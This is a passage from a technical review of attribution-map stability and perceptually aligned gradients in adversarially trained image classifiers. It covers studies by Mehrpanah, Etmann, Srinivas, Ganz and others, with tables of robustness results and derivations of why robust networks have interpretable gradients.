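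ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that splits the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's parameters instead of the image. The explicit penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss, which made training about four times slower.

For the ResNet-50, the larger rate reduced the angle by which an attack typically rotated the attribution map from about 36 degrees to about 6. This matched the explicit penalty with a quarter of the computation. The transformer's maps were already stable and improved less. Its training also failed when every layer used the large rate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues gave the final classification layer a rate ten times smaller.

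The last row shows why sensitivity should be paired with a second measure. Switching the trained ResNet-50 to a smoother activation function made its maps almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. β-smoothing doesn't change the predictions, so a user might not notice how much the explained network differs from the original.

Mehrpanah and colleagues' baseline was weak, reaching 77% accuracy on ImageNette, while Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% with ordinary training and a smaller ResNet. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set training loss so that they could compare networks at equal loss, and a fully trained network may gain less from a larger learning rate. They ran the competing methods at the smaller learning rate because some diverged at higher ones. Their attack used only 10 steps, while the 2019 and 2020 tests used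 50 or 100.

Results on other datasets were less clear. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the larger rate lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. The explicit penalty raised it to 0.57. On STL-10, a small dataset of 96 by 96 photographs, the sensitivity of a small transformer's gradient fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

### Maps made from attention weights

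A transformer's attention weights measure how much each patch draws on every other patch, and people often display them as an explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that changes that stabilize gradient maps often do not stabilize attention maps.

They blame the softmax step, and their argument uses entropy, which is highest when attention falls equally on all patches. If the entropy must stay close to its maximum, every possible map is nearly uniform, so no attack can change it much. A larger learning rate allows lower entropy, so the maps can be more concentrated and an attack can change them more. As with Proposition 1, the proof concerns the largest possible change and doesn't determine the actual one.

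To test the role of softmax, the researchers trained transformers with unnormalised attention that uses the GELU function instead of softmax. The table gives the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on ImageNette.

| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, larger rate | No softmax, ordinary rate | No softmax, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
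| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout through the layers | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow through the layers | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the larger rate made most of the maps less stable. But the ordinary network's maps were stable largely because they were nearly uniform. Its attention had an average entropy of 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 99% of the patches. At the larger rate the entropy was 5.03, equivalent to about 79% of the patches, so some of the stability was lost because attention became more selective.

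Removing softmax only partly restored the benefit. Three kinds of map improved, one stayed the same and one became worse. The benefit also appeared only with GELU, and a model trained with softmax can't reuse its weights once softmax is removed. Softmax isn't always an obstacle, since on CIFAR-10 the larger rate made three of the five maps more stable with softmax in place.

### Models, methods and measures

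The same change in training can make one attribution method more stable and another less stable, even when attention maps aren't involved. On CIFAR-10, a larger learning rate lowered the ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 for the input gradient and from 0.27 to 0.08 for Grad-CAM, a coarse map made from a late layer's activations and gradients. But it raised sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.14 for integrated gradients and from 0.06 to 0.13 for DeepLIFT. On ImageNette, by contrast, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the sensitivities of different methods were highly correlated.

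Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the attribution method. They studied changes to the network rather than the input. They trained three standard image classifiers to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes could not explain a changed map.

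The paper's main measure divides the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either. With LayerCAM, which weights each position in a late layer separately, InceptionV3 was the most stable at 0.777, followed by DenseNet201 at 0.699 and ResNet50V2 at 0.519. With Grad-CAM++, which gives each whole feature map one weight, DenseNet201 led at 0.690, followed by InceptionV3 at 0.643 and ResNet50V2 at 0.383. Only the top two models changed places, though the paper calls this a complete reversal.

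Elangovan and Ting recommend that researchers either report at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations or limit their claims to the method they tested. Their results suggest that claims should also name the measure used, because ResNet50V2 ranked last under both methods when measured by overlap but first under both when measured by the correlation between the two maps' scores.

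## Perceptually aligned gradients and the models that have them

The students who preferred the adversarially trained networks' maps were responding to perceptual alignment, a property researchers had described years earlier. Input gradients are perceptually aligned when people recognise them as related to the class. An ordinary classifier's gradient map tends to look like speckle, while an adversarially trained classifier's often shows the shape of the object.

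### The map test and the step test

Researchers check for alignment in two ways. The map test displays the gradient at one image and asks whether it looks like the object in the picture. The step test follows the gradient repeatedly towards a chosen class $c$ and asks whether the image turns into a recognisable member of that class. A typical step is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x_t+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla S_c(x_t)}{\|\nabla S_c(x_t)\|_2}\right),$$

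where $S_c$ is the class score, $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the image back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original if it has left.

This is an adversarial attack with a much larger budget than usual. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, allowed an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 on ImageNet photographs with colour values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this budget changes each value by about 0.10. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, which changes each value by only 0.009 when spread evenly. On an ordinary network, even the large budget produces little more than a grainy version of the starting photograph.

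A gradient can pass one test and fail the other. The score $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ has the gradient $x$, so its map is the image itself, but following the gradient only makes the image brighter. If a linear classifier's weights form a template of each class, steps along its gradient add the template to any photograph, but its map is the same for every photograph and can't outline the dog in a particular one. ART trains the gradient to resemble the image, so it aims mainly at the map test.

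### Aligned, sparse and stable

A gradient can be aligned, sparse or stable without having the other two properties, although people often describe the gradients of robust networks as having all three. A linear classifier with noisy-looking weights has a perfectly stable map that doesn't look like anything recognisable. A map with its whole score on ten scattered pixels is very sparse and just as meaningless. The difference between a photograph and the average picture of another class is recognisable as a ghostly image, but it covers nearly every pixel. A network could also highlight a dog's head in one photograph and its tail in a near-identical copy. Both maps would look like parts of a dog, but they would have no top-scoring pixels in common.

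Neither the Gini index, which measures sparsity, nor top-k overlap, which measures stability, measures both properties. In Bhusal and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training made attribution maps sparser but worsened their relative output stability.

### The first observations

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the gradient of the loss at each pixel and found that adversarial training made these gradient maps much closer to what people see. They had reason to expect this, because adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes, as people do, and so should make it more like human vision. The argument is incomplete, because a network that gives every image the same label also ignores those changes.

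The paper was mainly about how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be robust. In its worked example, one feature matches the label, $+1$ or $-1$, 95% of the time, and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a variance of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses this correlation, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on such data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

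Real robust networks also tend to give up accuracy, and the one that Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used to generate ImageNet pictures was right only 45% of the time. They turned the step test into a general tool for making images. To generate a member of class $y$, they drew a blurry starting image $x_0$ from a normal distribution fitted to real images of that class, then solved

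$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon}L(x',y)$$

with projected gradient descent. Small changes to the same procedure filled in missing regions, turned horses into zebras and converted sketches into pictures. The network was a ResNet-50 with default settings, and the examples in the paper are random rather than hand-picked.

The starting images already contain colours and layouts typical of the class, so not everything recognisable in the result comes from the gradient. Tests that start from a photograph of a different class avoid this problem.

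The horse and zebra experiment also had failures. When Santurkar and colleagues used classifiers trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, some of the changes appeared in the background instead of on the animal. A robust network's gradient can only add features that the network has learned, and they suggest that a classifier may learn little about the object when the background is enough for the task.

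### Scoring a resemblance

Most of the evidence that gradients are perceptually aligned comes from looking at pictures. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) calls alignment a qualitative trait with no metric, partly because there are countless equally good ways to make an image look more like a cat. Judgments of alignment can depend on which pictures researchers print, how much they let the image change and how they scale the map for display. In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of the image-synthesis paper found a number of the generated images very noisy and thought some looked like blends of several pictures.

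Judgements by eye have led to conflicting accounts of the same methods. *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that penalising the size of the input gradient leads to maps that people can interpret. But Ganz and colleagues write that networks trained with such penalties don't have aligned gradients. The disagreement may come from using different tests, since Ganz and colleagues rely on the step test.

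Measures of generated-image quality can quantify the results of the step test. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure their pictures did much worse than BigGAN's, scoring 36.0 against 7.4.

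Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. The attack therefore partly inflates the Inception Score, so FID is the better guide here. Their enlargements of shrunken photographs allowed an even more reliable check, because they could be compared with the originals. The robust network's versions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for ordinary interpolation, or about 5% less squared error. The gain is small, and the procedure also used the class label, which interpolation does not.

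A third approach compares the network's gradient with a reference. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses the score of the data distribution, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which points towards more probable images. On CIFAR-10, the perceptual similarity between the two rose with robustness up to a point, but weakly robust and excessively robust networks were not aligned. The comparison still depends on judgement, because researchers have to choose a similarity measure and estimate the score of an unknown distribution.

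A network that passes these tests may still classify images differently from how people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. It compares the main directions of that region with the directions that account for 90% of the variation in natural images. For ordinary networks the match was consistent with chance, and for the most robust ones it was only slightly better. A network's gradient may add convincing stripes to a photograph of a horse even though the network would also classify many unrecognizable inputs as zebras.

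### Randomised smoothing

Kaur and colleagues asked whether aligned gradients come from adversarial training in particular or from robustness in general. They tested randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by averaging the network's output over many noisy copies:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The averaging makes it possible to certify that the prediction stays the same within some $\ell_2$ radius of the image. The network $f$ was an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise. For the step test, Kaur and colleagues raised the average logit of the target class and estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. This estimate is a SmoothGrad map with 20 samples.

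Pictures made with the smoothed network took on recognisable features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. But they often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of $\sigma=1$, the steps tended to produce a single object, while at $\sigma=0.25$ they scattered parts of the object around the image.

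Adversarial training is therefore not the only source of aligned gradients. However, the main experiment combined training on noisy images with averaging the network's gradients at test time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

### Budgets too small for much robustness

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) tested how much robustness a network needs to have perceptually aligned gradients. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 10 steps of projected gradient descent.

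| Training budget | Accuracy | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The ordinary network's gradient maps looked like noisy versions of the image, while the adversarially trained networks' maps followed the object at every training budget, even the smallest. Aggarwal and colleagues then perturbed images by up to 32/255 to move them away from their correct class, without choosing a target class. Images perturbed using the ordinary network only became noisier, but those perturbed using the adversarially trained networks changed from a cat to a dog or from a truck to a car.

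*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reported a trade-off between accuracy and interpretable gradients. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, though, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop. Later work on image synthesis, such as *MAGIC* (2022), used a "quasi-robust" classifier of this kind because it combines high accuracy with structured gradients.

The smallest budget also did well on a numerical version of the map test. Like Singh and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues checked whether a box fitted to the heat map located the bird in a photograph. The box was correct for 60% of images after ordinary training, 78% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.5, and 70% with a budget of 2. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 2 also lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 70%.

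The network trained at 1/255 is less fragile than the paper's description suggests. It withstood about a third of the attacks at four times its training budget, while the ordinary network withstood almost none. The experiment shows that alignment needs little robustness, but leaves open whether it needs any. The apparent conflict with the 2023 finding that weakly robust networks are not aligned may arise because each paper chooses its own budget below which robustness counts as "weak".

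### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels each pixel rather than the whole image. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) compared four such networks. One was an ordinary pre-trained network. Another had a robust backbone, the part that extracts features, but an output stage with no adversarial training. The other two, with 50 and 101 layers, were adversarially trained throughout.

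The table gives the share of pixels labeled correctly and the mean overlap between predicted and true regions across 21 classes. The attack had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

| Network | Pixels correct | Mean overlap | Pixels correct, attacked | Mean overlap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 60.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Robust backbone only | 82.1% | 19.0% | 68.4% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial, 50 layers | 88.2% | 32.2% | 80.4% | 15.5% |
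| Adversarial, 101 layers | 82.0% | 6.8% | 74.5% | 4.5% |

Sandoval-Segura used inpainting as the step test. He blanked out a 100-by-100-pixel square and followed the gradient to make the network's output match the correct labels. Both adversarially trained networks usually filled the square with plausible colours and shapes, such as the rudder of an aircraft. The ordinary network filled it with fine, repetitive patterns. The robust backbone helped, but its results were too poor to count as aligned. None of the networks could produce a face, and the pictures were less realistic than those Santurkar and colleagues had made with a classifier.

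The pixel accuracies overstate how well these networks work. If 80% of the pixels were background, a network that labelled everything as background would get 80% of pixels right but have a mean overlap of about 4%. The 101-layer network is not far above that baseline, probably because it had only three passes through the training data. Yet it filled in plausible detail. The network with the robust backbone did not, despite a higher mean overlap under attack, so greater robustness did not come with better alignment here.

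### Training the gradient directly

Ganz and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether aligned gradients make a network robust. To test this, they needed to produce such gradients without training on perturbed images. Their objective adds a penalty for the angle between the network's gradient and a target $g(x,c)$, for each of the classes:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xS_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big).$$

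Three kinds of target point from the image to a representative of the class, $g(x,c)=r_c-x$. The representative is one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the class member nearest to $x$. The fourth kind comes from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step by estimating which direction makes a noisy image $x_t$ more probable. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t),$$

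so subtracting the model's general direction from its direction for class $c$ leaves the change that makes the image more typical of $c$. Ganz and colleagues used medium noise levels, because the difference is meaningless with too little noise and has little to do with the original image with too much.

They used the step test to confirm that the networks had aligned gradients, then attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 or an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 8/255.

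| Training | ResNet-18 accuracy | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Transformer accuracy | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% | 79.0% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
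| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

The diffusion targets brought the ResNet close to adversarial training under $\ell_2$ attacks. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they gave 66% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training. They gave 29% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they gave 25%, compared with 2% for the ordinary network. Adding the penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 5.3 points.

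These large effects may not come from the gradients' meaning. The score $-\tfrac12\|x-r_c\|^2$ has gradient $r_c-x$, so a network can approach the one-image and class-mean targets by scoring each class by how close the image is to that class's representative. Suppose an image lies 10 units from its own class's representative and 11 from another's, and the two representatives are 12 apart. The image would have to move at least 0.875 to change class, which is more than the budget of 0.5. This holds whatever the representatives look like, and one arbitrary image did about as well as the class mean. A useful control would be to give each class a fixed noise pattern as its representative and measure how much robustness remains.

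A different complication with the diffusion targets is that the diffusion model's gradients may carry over some of the benefit of training on noise, because the model learns from noisy images, much like the network in randomised smoothing.

### What implies what

A model can have aligned gradients without being highly robust. The network trained at 1/255 had them but kept only 4.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Ganz and colleagues judged that the transformers trained towards class representatives had better-aligned gradients than the ordinary transformer, yet almost every $\ell_\infty$ attack on them succeeded.

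Robustness alone doesn't guarantee alignment either. A network that gives every image the same scores can't be attacked, but its gradient is zero everywhere. The experiments support a weaker connection, since every aligned network whose robustness these researchers measured resisted at least one kind of attack better than its ordinary counterpart. Ganz and colleagues also found that increasing $\lambda$ improved both the pictures and the robustness.

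### Guiding generators and drawing counterfactuals

Image generators now do most of the synthesis that Santurkar and colleagues did with a classifier alone, but gradients from a robust classifier can still guide them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reported better images when a robust classifier, rather than an ordinary one, guided a diffusion model towards a class. For the same reason, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier for guidance.

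In January 2026, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, applied robust networks to the explanation of ordinary ones. A counterfactual image is a slightly changed version of the input that the classifier puts in another class. For an ordinary classifier, a search for the smallest such change usually finds an adversarial example, which explains nothing to a viewer. Zaher and colleagues therefore measured the size of a change with the internal layers $h_k$ of a robust ResNet-50. They built a path of images $x_0,\dots,x_T$ with an image generator and minimised

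$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\|h_k(x_{i+1})-h_k(x_i)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $w_k$ corrects for the size of each layer. The path first runs from the input to a real example of the target class. The method then frees the far end and pulls it back towards the input, while a classification term keeps it in the target class.

On photographs of animal faces, 95% of the generated images changed the classifier's decision. Their FID was 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. One earlier method stayed closer to the input in raw pixels, with a distance of 0.73 against 1.14, but its images were almost nine times as far away when measured in a robust network's features. That measure favours the method of Zaher and colleagues, which minimises distance in robust features, although they used a separate robust network for the measurement. The method can work even if the explained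 classifier's own gradients are not aligned, so a convincing image may reflect the robust network and the generator more than the classifier it is meant to explain.

Recognisable gradients can also reveal what a network learned from private data. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a network's gradients to reconstruct what its training images looked like, such as a face from one of its classes. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which networks became more vulnerable to inversion as their gradients became better aligned with the data.

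## Why adversarially trained models have aligned and sparse gradients

Adversarial training tends to produce gradients that show recognisable shapes and concentrate on fewer pixels, even though its loss has no term for how gradients look. Researchers have explained the shapes by an image's distance from the decision boundary and by the geometry of the set of natural images, and the sparsity by the norm that limits the attack.

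### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed that a network's gradient comes to resemble an image as the image gets further from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They defined the alignment of the two as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

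where $S$ is the score of the predicted class and $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient.

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $S(x)=w\cdot x$, alignment equals the distance to the boundary. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change the score by $|w\cdot x|$. A step of length $t$ changes the score most when it is parallel to $w$, by $t\|w\|$. The shortest step that reaches the boundary therefore has length $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, which is the alignment $\alpha(x)$ because the gradient of $S$ is $w$. With $w=(4,3)$, the image $(3,4)$ is 4.8 from the boundary, almost its full length of 5. The image $(3,-4)$ is at right angles to $w$, so it lies on the boundary.

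A similar equality holds for ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, which implies $S(x)=x\cdot\nabla S(x)$. Biases add a remainder. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival, $g$ the gradient of that difference and $\beta$ the part of it that comes from the biases. Then $\Delta=x\cdot g+\beta$, and

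$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\|g\|}\;\le\;\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}.$$

The left-hand side estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear between the input and the boundary. A large distance therefore requires a large alignment, unless the biases contribute a lot. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the estimate correlated closely with the distances that a strong attack found. But $g$ compares two classes, and people usually look at the gradient of one class score. Using that gradient instead adds another error term and makes the bound much looser.

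To test the link, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths of regularisation. They penalised the squared length of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single network, alignment and distance were highly correlated across images on MNIST, but not visibly correlated on ImageNet.

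The ImageNet result is a serious problem for the explanation. The median of $x\cdot\nabla S$ there was close to zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it, which $\alpha$ doesn't show because it takes the absolute value. Etmann and colleagues therefore interpret the rise in median alignment as a wider spread of these products. They attribute the weak link between robustness and alignment to the network's nonlinearity. In the bound above, the alignment term made up less than 55% of the right-hand side for the least robust ImageNet network and almost 85% for the most robust. They conjecture from this that the penalty also made the network more linear. On MNIST, however, the alignment term's share fell.

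The theory also requires very little resemblance between the image and the gradient. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of about 28. If the decision boundary of a bias-free network is 0.5 away from the image, the cosine between the image and the gradient need only be 0.018, compared with a typical value of 0.014 for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions.

The cosine even depends on which brightness counts as zero. The two-pixel image $(0.6,\,0.4)$ and $w=(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.20. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel turns the image into $(0.1,\,-0.1)$ and raises the cosine to 1, although every decision and every distance stays the same. Alignment is therefore a good measure of distance to the decision boundary but a poor measure of how much the gradient looks like the image. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On MNIST, for instance, black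 pixels add nothing to the product $x\cdot\nabla S$, even if the map correctly marks a stroke that is missing there.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Almost every array of pixel values looks like noise. Natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface in the space of all arrays, and researchers call this surface the data manifold. Starting from a picture of a dog, a small step along the manifold gives another plausible picture, such as the same dog with its head tilted, while a step off it adds something like static.

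Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful when a network responds less to steps away from the surface than to steps along it. They call this off-manifold robustness. Let $P_\perp$ keep only the part of a vector that is perpendicular to the surface at $x$, and let $u$ be Gaussian noise. Their theorem equates two ratios in the limit of very small noise:

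$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+P_\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|P_\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The left side is the network's sensitivity to perpendicular noise as a share of its sensitivity to all noise. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the surface. For small noise, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is close to $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Perpendicular noise alone gives $\sigma^2\|P_\perp\nabla f\|^2$, and dividing this by the mean square for all noise gives the right side. For example, if the surface is horizontal and the gradient is $(3,1)$, both ratios are 1/10.

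The theorem is close to a restatement, since both ratios describe the same gradient. The explanation also depends on the claims that robust training mainly reduces sensitivity to changes that move an input off the surface, and that a gradient along the surface looks meaningful to people.

For linear models, the first claim follows from a simple argument. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. Any part of $w$ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs raises the penalty without changing the predictions on them, so training removes it. In a deep network, a penalty on the squared gradient also splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. Only reducing the part along the surface conflicts with reducing the classification loss, so the perpendicular part should be easier to reduce. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't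 made this argument rigorous.

For the second claim they consider the best possible classifier, one that knows the true distribution of each class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes the same amount to every $\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$. The probabilities $p(j\mid x)$ sum to 1, so the background cancels and the gradient contains only features that distinguish the classes. Srinivas and colleagues call these features the signal and everything else the distractor. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they follow the signal.

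The proof also assumes that every term in this formula points along the data manifold, which can be false. Suppose the images of one class lie on a horizontal line and those of another class lie on a parallel line above it, with a little noise around both. Only height distinguishes the classes, so the best classifier's gradient is vertical, perpendicular to both lines. The argument works when the classes share one surface, so that a cat image can change gradually into a dog image through images of plausible animals. It is also of little use for datasets with many varied classes, where the background is often a clue to the class and so is part of the signal.

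### Weak, useful and excessive robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested these ideas with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They used gradient penalties, training with noise, and adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget, each at many strengths. To estimate the surface around each image, they trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. A random gradient would have only about 4% of its squared length along a 128-dimensional surface.

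With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to noise away from the surface than along it. As regularisation increased, sensitivity away from the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it hardly changed. Beyond a certain strength, the networks also became less sensitive along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply. Srinivas and colleagues call this range excessive robustness, because a network that does not respond to changes between plausible images can no longer tell the classes apart.

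For all three kinds of training, the gradients were most similar to the score of the data distribution in the middle range, before accuracy dropped. A diffusion model estimates this score as $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, where $D$ removes noise of level $\sigma$ from the image $x$. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the most heavily trained networks again lost both accuracy and similarity to the score.

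The diffusion score is an imperfect reference for the theory because it describes whole images, including backgrounds. The best classifier's gradient should leave out any background that carries no information about the class. A network whose gradient matched the score perfectly would therefore contradict the hypothesis on data with such backgrounds.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this more directly in a smaller experiment. They placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. Because the letter is a clear shape that appears in every image, this result is stronger evidence for the distinction between signal and distractor than the comparison with diffusion scores.

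### What happens far from real photographs

The theorem applies only to very small changes around real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined networks much further away. For 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability of at least 90%. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

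$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the main directions. The ratio equals the number of directions if all the variances are the same. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10.

These figures imply that any off-manifold robustness holds only near real images. If the surface were flat and a network were insensitive to every change away from it, following the gradient would leave most of the starting noise in place, and the resulting images would still vary in thousands of directions. But the most robust networks became confident only after most of that noise was gone.

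The 90% threshold may account for part of the drop. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60 to 70% to test photographs they classify correctly, so the sampled images receive higher probabilities than real photographs typically do.

The samples also show that alignment near photographs doesn't extend to noise. A network that withstood 43% of attacks at 8/255 produced only noise-like images when the search started from noise. Aggarwal and colleagues' network was similarly robust, though against a weaker attack, and following its gradients turned a photograph of a cat into a dog. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable samples, and only for a few classes. In one of these networks, the deer, dog and horse classes gave recognisable samples and had participation ratios of 80 to 140.

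### Weak features and small weights

Work on sparsity began with one-layer models. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how a single training step changes each weight. They start from the one-layer adversarial loss derived earlier, $g(\epsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w\cdot x)$, with labels $y=\pm1$. At a learning rate of 1, gradient descent changes weight $i$ by

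$$\Delta w_i=g'(\cdot)\,\big(y\,x_i-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big).$$

Let $a_i$ be the average of $y\,x_i$, which measures how strongly feature $i$ is associated with the label. Chalasani and colleagues proved that if the feature is independent of the others given the label, a positive weight on it grows on average by at most $\overline{g'}(a_i-\epsilon)$, where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss. The weight therefore shrinks on average when $a_i$ is below $\epsilon$. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features had a strength of 0.03 and the attacker could shift each of them by 0.06, so adversarial training would push their weights towards zero.

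Small weights give sparse attributions. In a one-layer model, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is proportional to $(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so a feature with zero weight gets a score of zero.

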